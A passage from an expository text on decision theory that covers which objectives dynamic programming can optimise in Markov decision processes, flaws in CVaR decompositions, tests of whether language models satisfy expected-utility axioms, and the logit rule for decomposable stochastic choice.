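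Jaffray doubts that a self would accept a sacrifice, however large, for the sake of an undominated plan. In a further version, each self accepts a continuation only if the loss, compared with the best continuation it could enforce, is no more than a fixed amount. This version can fail, because every undominated plan may require some self to lose more than this amount.

### Which objectives allow exact planning

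*Reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards, usually models the problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward. The process then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Here a state is the agent's situation, such as a position on a board, whereas a state in Savage's sense settles everything the agent is uncertain about. The sum of the rewards is the *return*, and a *policy* specifies which action to take in each state.

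The usual objective is the average return. If h steps remain, the best average the agent can get from state x is

Vₕ(x) = maxₐ [r(x, a) + Σ p(x′ | x, a) Vₕ₋₁(x′)],

where r(x, a) is the average reward for action a, p(x′ | x, a) is the probability of moving to x′, and V₀ is 0. Dynamic programming computes V₁ for every state, then V₂, and so on.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which other objectives this method can optimise exactly when the number of steps is finite. To give it the best chance, they let it store the whole probability distribution of future reward at each state instead of a single number. At each state, the method takes the action whose distribution scores highest on the objective. They proved that it can find the best policy in every process only if the objective has two properties:

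- *Independence*: mixing two distributions with the same third one does not reverse their ranking.
- *Translation*: adding the same sum to every return does not reverse their ranking.

Independence is necessary because an action can lead to several states by chance, and the choice in one of them must not depend on the prospects in the others. A continuous objective with this property ranks returns by expected utility, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Translation is necessary because the method ignores rewards that the agent has already received.

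Few utility functions satisfy translation. Suppose the utility of a return is its square root, and the last choice is between $36 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent that has earned nothing so far prefers the $36, by 6 to 5. An agent that has already earned $300 prefers the gamble, by 18.66 to 18.33. A method that looks only at future rewards must make the same choice for both. Marthe and colleagues prove that, among continuous objectives, only the average and the *exponential utilities* pass. For a return G, these are

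(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

where E is the expected value and λ is any number other than 0. The agent is risk averse if λ is negative and risk seeking if it is positive. Past rewards multiply every exp(λG) by the same factor, so they don't affect the ranking.

This result is much more restrictive than Gul and Lantto's because it requires the method to apply one fixed objective at every state of every process, and only to what can still happen. This requirement is consequentialism again, and it leads to independence as it did in Hammond's theorem. Gul and Lantto let the agent's local utility function vary from tree to tree. Their trees also give rewards only at the end, so translation is not an issue.

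An agent can handle translation by keeping track of how much reward it has received. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add this running total, which they call *stock*, to the state. Dynamic programming can then optimise any expected utility, provided the number of steps is finite and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. They also trained an agent this way to play the Atari game Pong, and it could reach various requested scores instead of always playing for the highest. Adding stock makes the problem much larger, because the total can take many values.

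Planning with stock still requires independence. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that if the objective is not *indifferent to mixtures*, their method fails in some decision process. Indifference to mixtures means that if one policy does at least as well as another from every starting state, it also does at least as well when the starting state is random. The disappointment-averse agent violates this condition, because adding a 0.89 chance of nothing reverses its preference for the certain million.

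This agent can use the halving algorithm to plan in any finite, undiscounted process, because each round only has to maximise an ordinary expected utility, which dynamic programming with stock can do. The agent satisfies solvability even though its objective fails the tests in both papers.

Reinforcement learning often *discounts* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. With discounting, exponential utilities no longer pass, because a delay shrinks all future rewards and can change the agent's attitude to a given risk. Processes that can continue forever cause a further problem. Suppose an agent wants only to maximise the probability that its return is above zero. It can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and face the same choice again. Waiting one more step never lowers the probability, as long as the agent eventually takes the reward. Ávila Pires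 and colleagues show that dynamic programming may therefore choose to wait every time, so the agent never gets the reward.

### Planning for the worst cases

Engineers who want a cautious agent often use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst share α of cases. With α = 1/2, it is the average of the worse half. CVaR is a rank-dependent objective and violates decomposability. Suppose an agent will see a coin land and can then choose, on either side, between $100 for certain and a 3/4 chance of $210:

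| Plan | Average of the worse half |
|---|---|
| $100 for certain on both sides | $100 |
| One of each | $75 |
| 3/4 chance of $210 on both sides | $105 |

An agent that starts with the certain $100 on both sides finds no single change worth making, and never reaches the best plan.

A popular method was meant to restore branch-by-branch planning by adding the risk level to the state. For a fixed policy, one can compute CVaR by imagining an opponent who decides how to spread the worst cases over the possible next states. Each next state then has its own risk level. The method computes the best action for every state and risk level and combines the results.

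Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this is wrong, however finely one divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, α is 1/2 and there are two equally likely starting states. In the first, the agent can take 0 for certain, or gamble on 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. In the second, it gets 10. The worse half of cases averages −14 if the agent plans to gamble and 0 if it plans to take the 0, so the best achievable value is 0, but the method gives 4.

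The error comes from the order of moves. The opponent should respond to the agent's plan, but the method lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the opponent has spread the worst cases. The agent can then gamble against some spreads and play safe against others, which no actual plan allows. Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms that rely on this mistake, and note an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. A similar decomposition works for *value at risk*, a cut-off that the return falls below with probability at most α.

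Methods that keep track of accumulated reward escape the problem. They use another formula for CVaR, the highest value over all numbers z of

z − E[max(z − G, 0)]/α.

For a fixed z, this is an expected utility, so the agent can decide each branch separately. In the coin example, the agent takes the certain $100 on both sides when z = 100, for a value of 100, and takes the gamble on both sides when z = 210, for a value of 105. The planner tries different values of z and keeps the best result. An agent that violates decomposability can therefore still plan efficiently if its objective has a suitable formula.

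Another response is to change the objective to a *recursive* risk measure, which applies a measure such as CVaR at every step and treats the value of each next state as if it were a sure reward. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that only measures built this way are consistent over time. An agent that uses one can solve its decision tree by working backward, but it generally violates the reduction principle.

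### What language models choose

Language models answer questions about gambles without being given an objective over outcomes to maximise, so researchers have to infer the models' preferences from their answers.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices that seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, made between outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and never below 88.9%, so each model's answers come close to a single ranking. But choices between outcomes without probabilities can't show that a model maximises expected utility, since disappointment-averse and rank-dependent agents also rank outcomes consistently. The study also examines a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour, so consistent answers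 may be a poor guide to what a model will do.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models directly on the independence axiom, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. They used versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3, all small compared with frontier models. To test independence, they asked a model to choose between two lotteries, then mixed each lottery with the same third one and checked whether the model's preference reversed. Models that reasoned in writing before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered immediately.

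However, the independence test is easy to pass. The models were prompted to maximise their monetary gain. In the published example, one option gives a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, each with $10 otherwise. Any agent that prefers more money will choose the first, including one that makes Allais's choices. A harder test would use lotteries where neither option dominates the other, without instructions on how to value them.

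In other tasks, the researchers gave no such instructions. They offered a choice between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payout was up to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning switched on, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 almost always chose the option with the higher average. An agent that always does this is an expected utility maximiser whose utility equals money, and so satisfies every axiom discussed here. But when the prompt asked the model to act as if it were mildly afraid, it never gambled.

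Tak and colleagues' result on unknown chances bears most on decomposability. They offered models $30 for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more consistently than people do. If they also chose it when black was the winning colour, they would have the preferences that Halevy showed to violate decomposability in his two-urn example. But the published prompt covers only red, so the models might have chosen the known urn because they treated red as less likely in the other.

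None of these studies tests betweenness or decomposability. Allais's choices would not be enough to test decomposability, because both disappointment-averse and rank-dependent agents make them, and only the disappointment-averse agents satisfy it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) also points out that Allais's choices need not violate independence. The philosopher Isaac Levi explained them in 1986 as the choices of someone who cannot fully compare the options.

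A direct test would give a model one act and ask whether it would switch to another if a coin landed heads, only if it landed tails, or in both cases. A model that rejected the first two switches but clearly preferred the third to keeping the original act would violate the axiom. Experimenters would have to repeat the questions with different wording and in different orders, because order alone can decide the answer. In the urn test, one of the Olmo3 models mostly followed the order in which the options appeared.

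A related test on people looks for the *disjunction effect*, in which someone would choose an option if they knew an event had occurred, and also if they knew it had not, but refuses it when they don't know. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir introduced the effect as a violation of the sure-thing principle. They also found it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Some players defect when they know what the other player has done but cooperate when they don't. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) reviews a continuing dispute over whether such findings conflict with ordinary probability theory. The findings are not clear evidence against decomposability either, because the axiom compares plans from the agent's point of view before it learns anything, while these experiments compare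 choices made with different information. Someone whose preferences change when they learn the result can show the effect and still satisfy the axiom.

### Another property called decomposability

Economists also use the word "decomposable" for a condition on random choice. If a shopper picks one of ten kinds of pasta and one of seven detergents, we can treat this as two decisions or as one choice among seventy pairs. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2024), in *Decomposable Stochastic Choice*, call a rule for random choice decomposable if both descriptions give the same probabilities. Whenever the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its two items, the probability of choosing that pair must equal the probability of choosing the pasta times the probability of choosing the detergent.

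They add two mild conditions: options with equal values are equally likely to be chosen, and small changes in value lead to small changes in probability. The only rule left is the *logit* rule, which chooses an option with value x with probability proportional to exp(βx), for some constant β.

A short argument shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a shopper choosing between options worth 0 and 1 is r times as likely to choose the 1. Combine a choice between 0 and 3 with three separate choices between 0 and 1. Taking the 3 and then three 0s gives the same total as taking the 0 and then three 1s, so the two combinations are equally likely. The shopper must therefore be r³ times as likely to choose the 3 as the 0 when that choice stands alone. Each extra unit of value multiplies the odds by r.

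Other common choice rules are not decomposable. *Probit* adds independent, normally distributed noise to each option's value and picks the highest. It chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 with probability 0.760, so across two unrelated choices of this kind it should pick the better option both times with probability 0.760², or about 0.578. When probit treats the two choices as one choice among four pairs, it picks the best pair with probability 0.617.

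An agent can have one of these properties without the other. The property in Grant, Kajii and Polak's axiom concerns the branches of a single uncertain prospect, while Sandomirskiy and Tamuz's concerns separate decisions and the noise in them. If outcomes are sums of money that depend on the state of the world, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz show that, under mild conditions, an agent that satisfies their property ranks acts by average money, apart from the noise. A risk-averse expected utility maximiser satisfies P2, and so the sure-thing version of decomposability, but does not choose this way.

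Language models also use the logit formula. A model computes a score for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and usually picks a token at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. This doesn't make its decisions decomposable in Sandomirskiy and Tamuz's sense, because its score for a pair of unrelated choices doesn't have to equal the sum of its scores for each.

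There is some evidence that language models violate decomposability. Under the logit rule, the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on the menu, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2023), in an earlier version of their paper, note that any rule that violates this condition also violates decomposability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested open-weight and frontier models on six conditions and found that they did worst on this one and largely met the other five. The condition is different from the independence axiom for lotteries, and a model that violates it may still satisfy betweenness.
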